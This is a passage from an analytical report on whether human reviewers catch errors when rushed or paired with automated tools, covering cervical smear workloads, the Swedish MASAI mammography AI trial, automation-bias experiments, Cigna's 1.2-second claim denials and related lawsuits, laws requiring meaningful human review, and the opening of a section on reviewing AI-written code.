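The same trial produced the main evidence against a link between speed and accuracy. The 12 readers' median times ranged from 46 to 148 seconds per case, and the quicker readers caught about as many abnormal slides as the slower ones. The fastest caught 92 percent, while one with a median of 116 seconds caught 81 percent. Because the trial compared different readers, it shows that some people can read quickly and well, but not that a slow reader could safely speed up. Cox's comparison of fast and slow chicken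 plants has the same limitation. Elsheikh's design is better suited to that question because it followed the same people as their workload rose, but nobody seems to have repeated it with Genius.

Laboratories are already using Genius to read faster. *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy* (Murphy, Weatherhead and colleagues, 2025) compared it with the older ThinPrep imager by having readers examine 1,500 routine cases with both. The average time per case fell from 133 seconds with ThinPrep to 65 with Genius. Readers and pathologists agreed with the original diagnosis on 85 percent of abnormal cases with Genius and 76 percent with ThinPrep, though the difference could be chance. They also called more normal cases abnormal when using Genius.

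Weatherhead, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time*, followed the same Dallas laboratory after it adopted Genius. Each reader's daily cases rose from 74.5 to 94.7, and the laboratory handled the same volume with eight readers a day instead of ten. The share of abnormal results rose from 4.9 to 6.4 percent, the opposite of what Elsheikh saw. That is reassuring, but it doesn't measure how many abnormal cases readers missed. Both studies had co-authors who work for Hologic.

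At 65 seconds each, 200 cases take about 3.6 hours, but the law requires readers to spread them over at least eight. Either readers could now safely do more than the old limit allows, or they are reading too fast. Rescreening cases that were passed at several different workloads would help show which is true.

### Staff and cost

The practical objection to any cap is that a laboratory needs more people to do the same work. A laboratory that fully reads 1,000 slides a day needs ten readers if the limit is 100 slides each, and 13 if it is 80. Readers are also getting scarcer. Murphy and colleagues report that the number taking a national proficiency test fell by 38 percent between 2005 and 2022. If a laboratory can't hire enough readers, patients wait longer for their results.

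Bredt, the inspector Paxton interviewed, said that some pathologists and medical directors consider the limit of 100 slides arbitrary and think certain readers might do better at higher volumes because they get into a rhythm. The readers' professional society, ASCT (2012), objected that the rule predates automated screening and asked for more flexibility. In *Automated Cytology Workload*, however, the consultant Gill (2012) thought that almost any lower limit would be an improvement, but that changing the number would not be enough. Published estimates of the cap's cost are hard to find, so its expense is difficult to weigh against the cancers it may help to catch.

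The 1988 law also restricts where people may read slides. In September 2025 the federal agency that enforces CLIA withdrew permission to review digital smear images remotely, on the grounds that the statute requires screening on the laboratory's premises, according to ASCP's *CMS Memo Revokes Remote Review of Cytology Digital Images* (2025). ASCP, the pathology society, disputes that reading and has asked the agency to reconsider (ASCP, 2026). Remote work could make scarce readers easier to find without reducing the time each has per slide.

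New York has long had a stricter limit of 80 cervical slides a day. A laboratory director may raise it to 96 for a reader with enough experience and a good record. In August 2026, the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) proposed a general limit of 100. Laboratories would no longer need special approval to go above 80, but they would still have to set each reader's limit based on performance and recheck 10 percent of the slides the reader passed.

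## Mammograms: fewer human readings without more missed cancers

A Swedish trial used AI to cut radiologists' mammogram readings by 44 percent, and screening missed a smaller share of cancers. This is the strongest evidence that less human review doesn't always mean more missed defects. The radiologists read most images once instead of twice, but nobody asked them to read faster. Experiments in which doctors have to hurry are much smaller, and their results are less reassuring.

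### How the trial worked

In European screening programs, two radiologists usually read each woman's mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and recall her for more tests if they suspect cancer. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether AI could make most second readings unnecessary. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading.

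Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe the steps in the AI group:

1. A program called Transpara gave each woman's images a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. Images with a score of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and images with a score of 10 went to two.
3. The radiologist could see the score from the start, but read the images before switching on the program's marks, which highlighted suspicious areas on images scoring 8 or more.
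4. The radiologist cleared the woman, recalled her, or sent a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists.

The researchers told radiologists to recall women whose images ranked in the riskiest 1 percent, unless the AI was obviously wrong. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups. Each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's images to read, so the better readers were unlikely to end up reading mostly for one group.

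### What it found

The table combines the screening results with the two-year follow-up, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, reported.

| Measure | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
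| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening. Some grow quickly after the screening, but others were already visible. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the trial's first report, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite reviews in which 20 to 30 percent of interval cancers had looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram.

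The AI group had 12 percent fewer interval cancers per woman, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20 percent, and narrowly did.

Sensitivity rose significantly, so the miss rate fell from 26.2 to 19.5 percent. This comparison needs some care, because random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet 420 were found in the AI group and 355 in the other. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the remaining 65 may be due to chance. The standard group probably has cancers like the others that haven't been found, and that will either turn up later or never cause harm. Finding a harmless cancer leads to needless treatment. Most of the extra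 cancers were small invasive tumors, and there was no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, which suggests that many were worth finding. Later screening rounds should settle whether they were.

Programs elsewhere have reported similar gains. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, reports that Danish screening with AI found 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings, up from 7.0, with a third less reading work. In a German study of 463,094 women, AI-supported reading found 6.7 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.7 without it. A British study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, found 10.4 percent more cancers and estimated that its main method could cut the work by up to 31 percent. These results support MASAI's finding on detection, but they are weaker evidence about missed cancers than MASAI itself, a randomized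 trial that followed women for two years.

### Why fewer readings did not mean more misses

Most of the readings avoided were of images very unlikely to show cancer. Lång and colleagues report that among the first 80,000 women in the trial, radiologists found one cancer for every 14 examinations with a score of 10, one for every 212 with a score of 8 or 9, and one for about every 5,000 with a score of 7 or less. Examinations with a score of 10 made up 7 percent of the total and accounted for 85 percent of the cancers found at screening.

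If a share h of the images gets two readings and the rest get one, the average is 1 + h readings per image. With h at 0.072, the average is 1.07 instead of two, a reduction of 46 percent. The actual reduction was slightly smaller because the meetings on difficult cases also count as readings. The highest-risk images still got two readings each while the others dropped from two to one, so the highest-risk images' share of the radiologists' initial readings rose from about 7 to about 13 percent.

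The second human reading had probably been adding little. Lång and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of earlier studies in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Double reading in MASAI found about five cancers per 1,000 in total. The AI also took over part of the checking, because its scores and marks could draw a radiologist's attention to something that a tired radiologist had missed. No group in MASAI had a single radiologist working without AI, so the trial can't show that removing the second reader would be safe without a replacement. When USDA cut online inspectors, it intended company sorters to replace them, but it never ran a randomized trial to see whether the sorters made up for the loss.

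The Swedish researchers had good reason to trust the scores from earlier testing. Transpara's developer had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries, with cancers confirmed by biopsy. In studies of old mammograms, 87 to 90 percent of the cancers found at screening received the top score. The trial also included a safety check after 80,000 women, and the researchers could have stopped it if detection in the AI group had fallen to three cancers per 1,000.

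Finally, Sweden's screening program could match its results against a cancer registry, where a cancer the radiologist had overlooked would usually appear once the woman fell ill. The researchers therefore did not have to rely on the radiologists' own records, whereas USDA's violation data depend on what inspectors themselves write down.

General AI output meets these conditions unevenly. Triage needs a score that predicts defects, and people can build and test one when they have many past examples with known answers. This is easier for a single question, such as whether a woman has cancer, than for a long text that can be wrong in dozens of ways. Transpara also checked images that it had not produced. If an AI model scores its own output or another model's, the scoring may have the same blind spots as the output, and the worst errors could get low scores.

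Even in mammography, triage is weakest on the cases people find hard. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the Transpara version used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 percent of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1 percent. But both versions gave the top score to only about 45 percent of interval cancers, so MASAI's rule would have sent more than half of those to a single reader.

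Feedback on errors varies even more. A crash shows that a program has a fault, but nobody may ever notice a false sentence in a report. An organization without the equivalent of a cancer registry can still have someone slowly re-examine a random sample of approved items, as cervical smear laboratories must. If it has neither and cuts human review, it won't know whether it is missing more errors.

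### Whether radiologists deferred to the AI

The Swedish radiologists still used their own judgment. They were told to recall every woman in the extra-high-risk group except the obvious false alarms, but they recalled only 38.9 percent, and the false-alarm rate hardly changed. Lång and colleagues nevertheless warn that automation bias could grow as radiologists come to trust a system with a good record. The women in MASAI were screened over 20 months, which may be too short for that bias to develop.

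People can also trust the machine too little. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used past records of 50,000 women at two London screening centers to test replacing the second human reader with an AI system from Google. Pairs of human readers decided the disputed cases. The combination was at least as accurate as two human readers, within the study's margin, and took an estimated 40 percent less reading time.

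Before those final decisions, the first reader and the AI had together flagged 32.4 percent of the cancers that would later appear between screenings. Afterwards, only 8.8 percent were still flagged. The human pairs overruled 93 correct AI recalls, most of them for cancers that doctors did not find until months or years later. Some of these decisions were understandable, because the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases that the researchers could check. The extra human review also removed many false alarms, but it increased the number of misses among these early cancers.

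### What happens when radiologists read faster

MASAI reduced the number of readings but did not measure how long each one took. Lång and colleagues assumed 50 examinations an hour, or 72 seconds each. Real readings may be much shorter. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) analyzed about 438,000 readings in Norway and found a median of 25 seconds and a mean of 41. A minority of long readings raised the mean. A radiologist can spend several minutes on a difficult image while the next one waits, which an inspector on a chicken line can't do.

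*The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies* (Sokolovskaya, Shinde and colleagues, 2015) describes a small American experiment that tested what happens when radiologists give up that freedom. Five radiologists each reported on 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at normal speed and a different 12 at about twice that speed. They made major misses in six of 60 reports (10 percent) at normal speed and 16 of 60 (27 percent) at the faster one. Four of the five did worse when reading faster.

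The increase was statistically significant, but five people are too few to represent radiologists in general. Because the two sets contained different scans, harder cases in the fast set may have caused some of the gap. In a 2015 interview, *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors*, Sokolovskaya called for a larger study at several hospitals with a more typical mix of cases, but nobody seems to have published one.

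The contrary evidence is no stronger. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a study of past reports in which 27 CT examinations with errors took an average of 25.8 minutes to report, compared with 25.0 minutes for those without. Thirty X-ray examinations showed no significant difference either. But radiologists spend longer on difficult scans and are also more likely to get them wrong, which could hide any harm from rushing. According to Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, a review by the radiologists Muroff and Berlin found that many papers on the subject used only a few readers and a limited number of images.

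Readers may also work faster with AI even when no one tells them to. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, a 2026 study, the median time per case fell from six seconds to three with AI support. One reader with 17 years' experience went from nine seconds to three. Accuracy did not change significantly, but a reader who looks for half as long has less chance to notice when the AI is wrong.

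### Hurry and automation bias

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether time pressure makes experts defer to AI. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, first without AI and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI model's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The estimates came from a real model that was very accurate on only about half of the images.

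The researchers counted automation bias when an expert's first estimate was on the correct side of 25 percent, a threshold for one kind of genetic test, and the expert then followed the AI to the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 assisted estimates, or 7 percent. There were 19 cases with the countdown and 19 without, so time pressure did not make these reversals more common. The 560 include many estimates where the AI was right, so the rate must have been higher among those where it could have misled the expert.

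Hurry did increase how far the experts moved toward the AI's figure. The study measured this reliance as:

Reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − first| + |final − AI|)

An expert who first estimates 20 percent, sees an AI estimate of 40 and settles on 30 has a reliance of 0.5. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant increase. When the AI led experts across the threshold, their final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. This is plausible, but each group had only 19 cases, and they varied widely, so the difference could easily be chance.

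The AI still helped on average. Hurried experts with AI were off by 12.2 percentage points, while unhurried experts without it were off by 13.6. Some of this improvement may come from practice, since everyone did the unaided round first. But at the 25 percent threshold, experts with AI changed 38 right answers to wrong ones and only 29 wrong answers to right ones. A few of these changes may be unrelated to the AI, because experts who repeat an estimate like this often give a different answer.

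A ten-second countdown is also a poor imitation of the pressure in a hospital, which comes from the cases still waiting. The experiment provides little evidence about how a reviewer performs in the sixth hour of a shift.

Other research suggests that it matters whether reviewers get time before or after they see the AI's advice. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on emergency medicine, cites studies in which people relied more on AI if they had little time to look at a case before seeing its advice. Having enough time afterwards made them less likely to follow it blindly. But *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) cites an experiment in which people with more time were more likely to drop their first decision and accept the AI's. It also cites one in which people under time pressure answered faster, and about as accurately, when the advice came first. An employer who wants speed therefore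 has a reason to show the AI's answer at once, even if this leaves the reviewer without an independent opinion. MASAI used a compromise in which radiologists saw the risk score first but had to study the image before seeing where the AI had marked a possible cancer.

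## Insurance claims denied in seconds, and what the law counts as human review

Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The figures come from company records cited in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), an investigation with the news service The Capitol Forum. The laws that require human review of such decisions mostly concern the reviewer's competence, authority and information, and none of those covered here sets a minimum review time.

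### How the denials worked

Cigna calls its system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The company listed certain tests and treatments and the diagnoses for which it would cover each one. When a doctor's office billed Cigna, software compared the codes on the bill with the list, and Cigna automatically paid the claims that matched. The software sent the rest to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims, who signed the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor told the reporters. That is 0.2 seconds per claim, less time than an inspector has for each bird on the fastest American chicken lines.

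Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Former Cigna employees said the company's medical directors never saw patient records. One patient, Nick van Terheyden, was a Maryland physician with persistent bone pain. A $350 blood test confirmed that he had a vitamin D deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay for the test, saying it was not "medically necessary". On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency, though van Terheyden could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer ruled in his favor seven months after the test.

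At 1.2 seconds each, Cigna's 300,000 denials took 100 hours. Three medical directors signed at least 264,000 denials in two months, and the busiest of them signed 121,000, which is about 40 hours' work at the average pace. This doctor could have slowed down, but even someone who did nothing else for the whole two months, or about 320 working hours, would have had less than ten seconds per claim, which is not enough to read the files. To give each of the 300,000 denials five minutes, Cigna would have needed nearly 80 full-time doctors.

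The average may also overstate the attention each claim received. A poultry inspector with a third of a second per bird at least has that bird in view, while a doctor who signs 50 denials at once may not have looked at any of them individually.

### Cigna's reply, and who gains from a denial

According to Cigna's *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and the company automatically pays 94 percent of the claims it checks this way. Cigna says the check comes after treatment, so it does not prevent anyone from getting care. The patient's doctor can resubmit the claim with a corrected code or appeal, and a doctor in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for a denied service. Cigna (2023) described the software as "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", and Cigna (2025) again denied in its court answer that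 PxDx is an algorithm.

Whether the software counts as AI makes little difference to the reviewer's position. Its simplicity does help Cigna's case, because checking a code against a list takes much less time than judging a medical history. A second or two might be enough. But the software has already done that check, and a doctor can add something only by noticing a patient whose circumstances the list doesn't account for, which requires opening the file.

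PxDx is a form of triage in which software clears most claims and passes the rest to a human. The Swedish mammography trial gave the riskiest images the most human attention, but Cigna gave its doctors almost no time for the claims it was about to refuse.

Cigna also controlled its reviewers, whereas meat inspectors work for the government. It employed the doctors, chose which procedures went on the list, designed the batches and sent each doctor a monthly scorecard of cases cleared. In 2014 it considered adding to the list a nerve test that it had been paying for without review. Its staff estimated that this would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Cigna added the test, although its staff also expected "a negative customer experience".

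Cigna replies that the savings go to its clients, mostly employers and the people they cover, and that its doctors have no incentive to deny claims. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that the system had certainly improved the company's finances. Both accounts could be partly true, because when an employer pays the medical bills and Cigna only administers the plan, the employer saves money directly, but Cigna still benefits because it can offer a cheaper plan.

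Nobody outside Cigna can calculate the miss rate, the share of unjustified denials that doctors signed anyway. Appeals reveal some mistakes, but Cigna expected only 5 percent of people to appeal, and those who do are probably not typical. Rep. DelBene's office (2026) cites a federal report in which 75 percent of appeals overturned private Medicare plans' denials of advance approval, but that figure doesn't show how many of the denials that weren't appealed were wrong.

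### What the court has decided

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case go ahead. The patients' insurance plans required a medical director to decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had met this requirement because doctors operated the system. The judge wrote that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plan's plain language. The reasoning resembles that of *Glickman*, in which watching someone else inspect a carcass did not count as inspecting it.

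California law also lets only a competent, licensed health professional deny care as medically unnecessary. The judge wrote that, by the patients' account, Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds per request, too little time even to oversee the algorithm. No statute specified how long a review should take, but the judge treated the time spent as evidence of whether a review had happened at all, which the courts in the meat cases had never done.

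This was a preliminary ruling, in which the judge had to assume the patients' allegations were true. The judge also found that three of the six patients could not challenge PxDx, because Cigna's evidence showed it had not used the system on their claims, and dismissed all six patients' legal claims for unpaid benefits. The remaining dispute is about how Cigna made its decisions, and Cigna could lose it even if every denial was correct under its coverage policies.

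In the two sides' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna calls the 1.2-second average inaccurate and says that its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a denial. It doesn't give its own figure there. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages by August 2026, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and the actual average may be in them.

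Only two of the original patients remain in the case, after a third left under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) that August. The parties proposed that the patients ask by October 29 to represent a wider class and that written arguments continue until March 2027. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

### Health insurance rules on human review

California strengthened its law in 2024 with the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025. It forbids an "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional competent in the clinical issues must decide after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Cigna's insistence that PxDx is not AI would help it little under this wording. A review by a doctor who saw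 only billing codes would probably not satisfy the act. But the act sets no minimum review time or maximum caseload, and federal law shields many employer-funded plans from state insurance rules.

The federal government is testing its own version in Medicare, the public insurance program for people over 65 and some disabled people. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR) began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and will run until the end of 2031, according to the *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. To be sure that Medicare will pay, doctors in those states need advance approval for more than a dozen procedures, such as steroid injections in the spine. Six technology companies use AI to help assess the requests.

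*AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson, 2026) explains that a human clinician must review every denial. The companies earn a percentage of what Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim. They lose their payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal, and CMS pays them less if they score badly on quality. CMS told KFF Health News that it prohibits pay tied to denial rates. That rule may stop a company from paying its clinicians a bonus for each denial, but the company still earns more when Medicare pays for less.

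CMS doesn't seem to have published any data on how long the clinicians spend on a denial. The time limit it enforces is a maximum of 72 hours for companies to reach a decision. Parker Poe (2026), a law firm, reports that CMS ordered Virtix Health, the contractor in Washington, to submit a corrective plan after it missed this deadline. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter in February, some for 23 days. The deadline is reasonable because patients need prompt answers, but it limits only the total wait, so a company with a backlog can meet it by giving each case less attention.

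The Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that about 62 percent of requests in Texas won approval at first, rising to 84 percent after a physician reviewed the rest. So the physicians approved about 58 percent of the requests that had failed the first check. This suggests they did much more than sign off on the software's recommendations, though some may have seen new information from the patient's doctor. The figures cover a short period in one state and don't show how many of the remaining denials were right.

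It is also unclear who makes the final decision. GAO concluded in May that WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies. An anonymous engineer told Think Global Health that CMS employees make the final decisions and that the AI plays little or no part in them. If the engineer is right, both the worry about people deferring to AI and the claim that AI makes the reviews efficient are largely unfounded.

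Critics have focused on the results. In Cohen (2026), *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published about 1,000 pages of government records and said they showed widespread delays and denials, along with reports of harm to patients. Doctors and patients made similar complaints in Tahir (2026), *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*. EFF also argues that AI recommendations often influence the people who review them.

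The first study of the program found that patients used the affected services significantly less, according to Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* adds that the study could not determine whether patients had needed the care they went without. Critics had expected the program to reduce use by blocking necessary care, while CMS wanted a reduction because it thought much of the care was wasteful.

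In July the Senate voted along party lines against ending the program (Olsen 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). Opponents may try again through the next spending bill, since the current funding law expires on December 11.

### What general laws require of a reviewer

Outside health insurance, the oldest of the main rules is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws, but under the first two, people can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

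The word "solely" gives companies a reason to add a human who does very little, because a decision with real human involvement falls outside the article. EU data protection regulators anticipated this in their 2018 guidance and said that a token gesture is not enough. They said the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice closed another loophole in the article in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bank could say that a person had made the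 decision, and neither company might have to answer for the automated part.

SCHUFA's lawyers could point to a human at the bank, as Cigna could point to its doctors. In both cases the judges considered how the decision was made, not just the person's formal role. But the EU court did not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the rule to apply, or how a regulator should measure that reliance.

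The EU AI Act deals with oversight more directly. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They should also be aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. For remote biometric identification, the act generally requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This is close to a staffing rule, but it doesn't limit how many matches they may check in an hour.

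These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the act, such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even then, the duties would probably not cover a system like PxDx. The list includes risk assessment and pricing in health insurance but not private insurers' claims decisions, and the act's definition of AI excludes software that only applies rules written by people.

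Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone judging this must consider how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers may define the term further. The act itself does not specify what the human must know or be able to do. The UK's data protection regulator has long advised that reviewers should be competent to question a recommendation and have the authority to reject it.

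California's privacy regulations, which the state approved in September 2025, are more specific. A business that uses automated technology for important decisions, such as those about jobs or loans, must comply from January 1, 2027. The rules do not apply if a human is sufficiently involved, which means that the person:

- knows how to interpret and use the output;
- reviews and analyzes the output and any other information relevant to the decision;
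- has the authority to make or change the decision.

These regulations won't cover most health insurance claims either, because the state's privacy law exempts most medical information that other health privacy laws already cover.

| Law | Competence | Authority to overturn | Information | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California health insurance law (2024) | Licensed and clinically competent | Yes, only the clinician may deny | Patient's history and circumstances | None |
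| GDPR Article 22 | In guidance | In guidance | In guidance: all relevant data | None |
| EU AI Act | Yes, with training | Yes | How the system works and what its output means | None |
| UK act (2025) | Left to guidance | Left to guidance | Left to guidance | None |
| California privacy regulations | Must know how to use the output | Yes | Output and other relevant information | None |

The laws differ most in what the reviewer has to know. The EU AI Act mainly requires reviewers to understand the machine, while California's health insurance law mainly requires them to know about the patient. A Cigna doctor could have understood the PxDx list without knowing anything about van Terheyden's bones. Lawmakers probably avoided setting a minimum review time because a credit application and a request for spinal surgery need very different amounts of attention. But a daily cap on cases, like the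 one for readers of cervical smears, would not require a fixed time for each case.

### Whether the human makes a difference

An employer can document a reviewer's competence with a license, authority with a job description, and access to information with a link to the file, but none of these shows that the reviewer opened the file. California's privacy regulations come closest to addressing this because they require the reviewer to analyze the information, but a regulator would still need some record of what the reviewer did. In Cigna's case, the public learned about the 1.2 seconds only because someone showed reporters internal documents.

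Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, makes the more fundamental objection that people mostly can't do what oversight policies expect of them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) compares 41 such policies with research on how people use algorithms. People struggle to tell when an algorithm is wrong, and may override it when it is right. In Green's view, requiring oversight can make things worse, because it lends legitimacy to a flawed algorithm and lets the agency or vendor blame the person overseeing it. Green proposes that agencies first show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and that the planned oversight works, and then submit the plan to public review.

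The medical studies support part of this, since pathologists sometimes followed incorrect AI output and British mammogram readers sometimes overruled correct output. But the Swedish mammography trial suggests that human oversight can work when reviewers have enough time and the organisation has tested the arrangement. That fits Green's proposal to demand evidence first better than general pessimism about human reviewers.

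It is tempting to test a reviewer by counting how often the reviewer overturns the machine. This doesn't work on its own. If the machine is wrong in a share e of cases and the reviewer catches a share s of those errors, then, ignoring correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly reverses, the overturn rate is:

O = e × s

If doctors overturn 1 percent of 300,000 proposed denials, or 3,000, the software might be wrong in 1 percent of cases and the doctors might be catching every error, or it might be wrong in 10 percent of cases and the doctors might be catching a tenth of the errors and signing 27,000 unjustified denials. Rechecking a random sample, as is done with cervical smears, would show which was true, and Cigna could have done it with a few hundred claims.

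A low overturn rate therefore doesn't prove that the reviewer is useless. Defenders of human review can also argue that it matters who is responsible, even if that person rarely disagrees with the machine. A doctor with the power to refuse can stop a batch when something has obviously gone wrong, and a named person can be questioned later. Van Terheyden became suspicious after reading a letter with a doctor's signature, and lawyers have since questioned Cigna's witnesses under oath. The lawsuit depends on the legal and contractual requirement that a doctor decide. If Cigna had been free to let software deny claims, the patients could have disputed their coverage but not the missing review.

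But these benefits mostly come after the harm and depend on someone complaining. If only one patient in 20 appeals, a reviewer can be accountable in principle but seldom have to explain a decision.

A stronger argument for requiring real review is that its cost protects patients, even when the reviewer catches no errors. Former insurance executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, reviewed by a nurse and then a doctor, can cost a few hundred dollars. Muney said that Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small bills than to dispute them. Denying a claim for the nerve test would have saved only about $135, so it would not have been worthwhile if a doctor had to read each file. Batch signing removed that protection, though the letters still carried a doctor's name.

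If denials are expensive, insurers will also pay for some useless tests, which will raise everyone's premiums. A legislature might reasonably allow automated denials for a short list of routine tests, as long as appeals are easy and someone audits the results. Allowing this openly would be more honest than requiring a doctor's decision and then accepting a signature in its place.

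## Software: reviewing AI-written code and approving an agent's actions

Software engineers review AI-written code before it goes into a product. They also approve or refuse the commands that an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps, proposes to run on their computers. A meat inspector has to keep up with the line, but code and commands can wait until someone is ready to look at them. People still seem to check much of this work lightly, sometimes because there is too much of it and sometimes because nearly all of it is harmless.

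### How fast people can read code

In code review, a second engineer reads a change before it joins the shared code. On GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, the author submits the change as a pull request. Reviewers comment on it, and someone authorized to do so merges it into the project or rejects it. Reviewers look for bugs, security holes, and code that will be hard to maintain.

When people wrote all the code, reviewers could more or less keep up, because an engineer might spend a day writing what a colleague could read in an hour. A coding agent can write the same amount in minutes, but the colleague still needs an hour to read it.

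The best-known measurements of code-reading speed are much older than coding agents. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analyzed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, by developers who timed their own work and logged their own mistakes. Review speed affected the share of defects that developers caught, even after the researchers allowed for differences in ability. Code reviews at 200 lines an hour or less caught more than half of the defects. The developers were reviewing their own programs, so someone new to the code might need longer.

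A study that ended in 2006 followed 50 developers at the network equipment maker Cisco through 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines of code. According to AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, reviewers should go no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, because faster reviewers found fewer defects per thousand lines. A summary by the programmer Mike Conley adds that 87 percent of reviews faster than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects than average. The study also recommends reading at most 200 to 400 lines at a time, for no more than 60 to 90 minutes. Cisco's reviews averaged about 1,280 lines, though a few very large ones may have raised the average.

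The Cisco study has two weaknesses. The company that sold Cisco its review software ran the study, which counted the defects that reviewers found but not the ones they missed. Simple code is quick to read and probably has fewer defects, so fast reviews would find fewer even if every reviewer was careful. Kemerer and Paulk's result is more convincing because they measured the share of defects caught.

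The time that a day's code needs is easy to calculate:

Hours of reading = lines to review ÷ lines read per hour

If an agent generates 2,000 lines of code a day, a reviewer needs ten hours to read them at 200 lines an hour, or four hours at 500. A reviewer with only one hour would have 1.8 seconds for each line, compared with 18 seconds at 200 lines an hour. Reading 2,000 lines an hour is twice the speed at which the Cisco study concluded that a reviewer probably isn't looking at the code at all.

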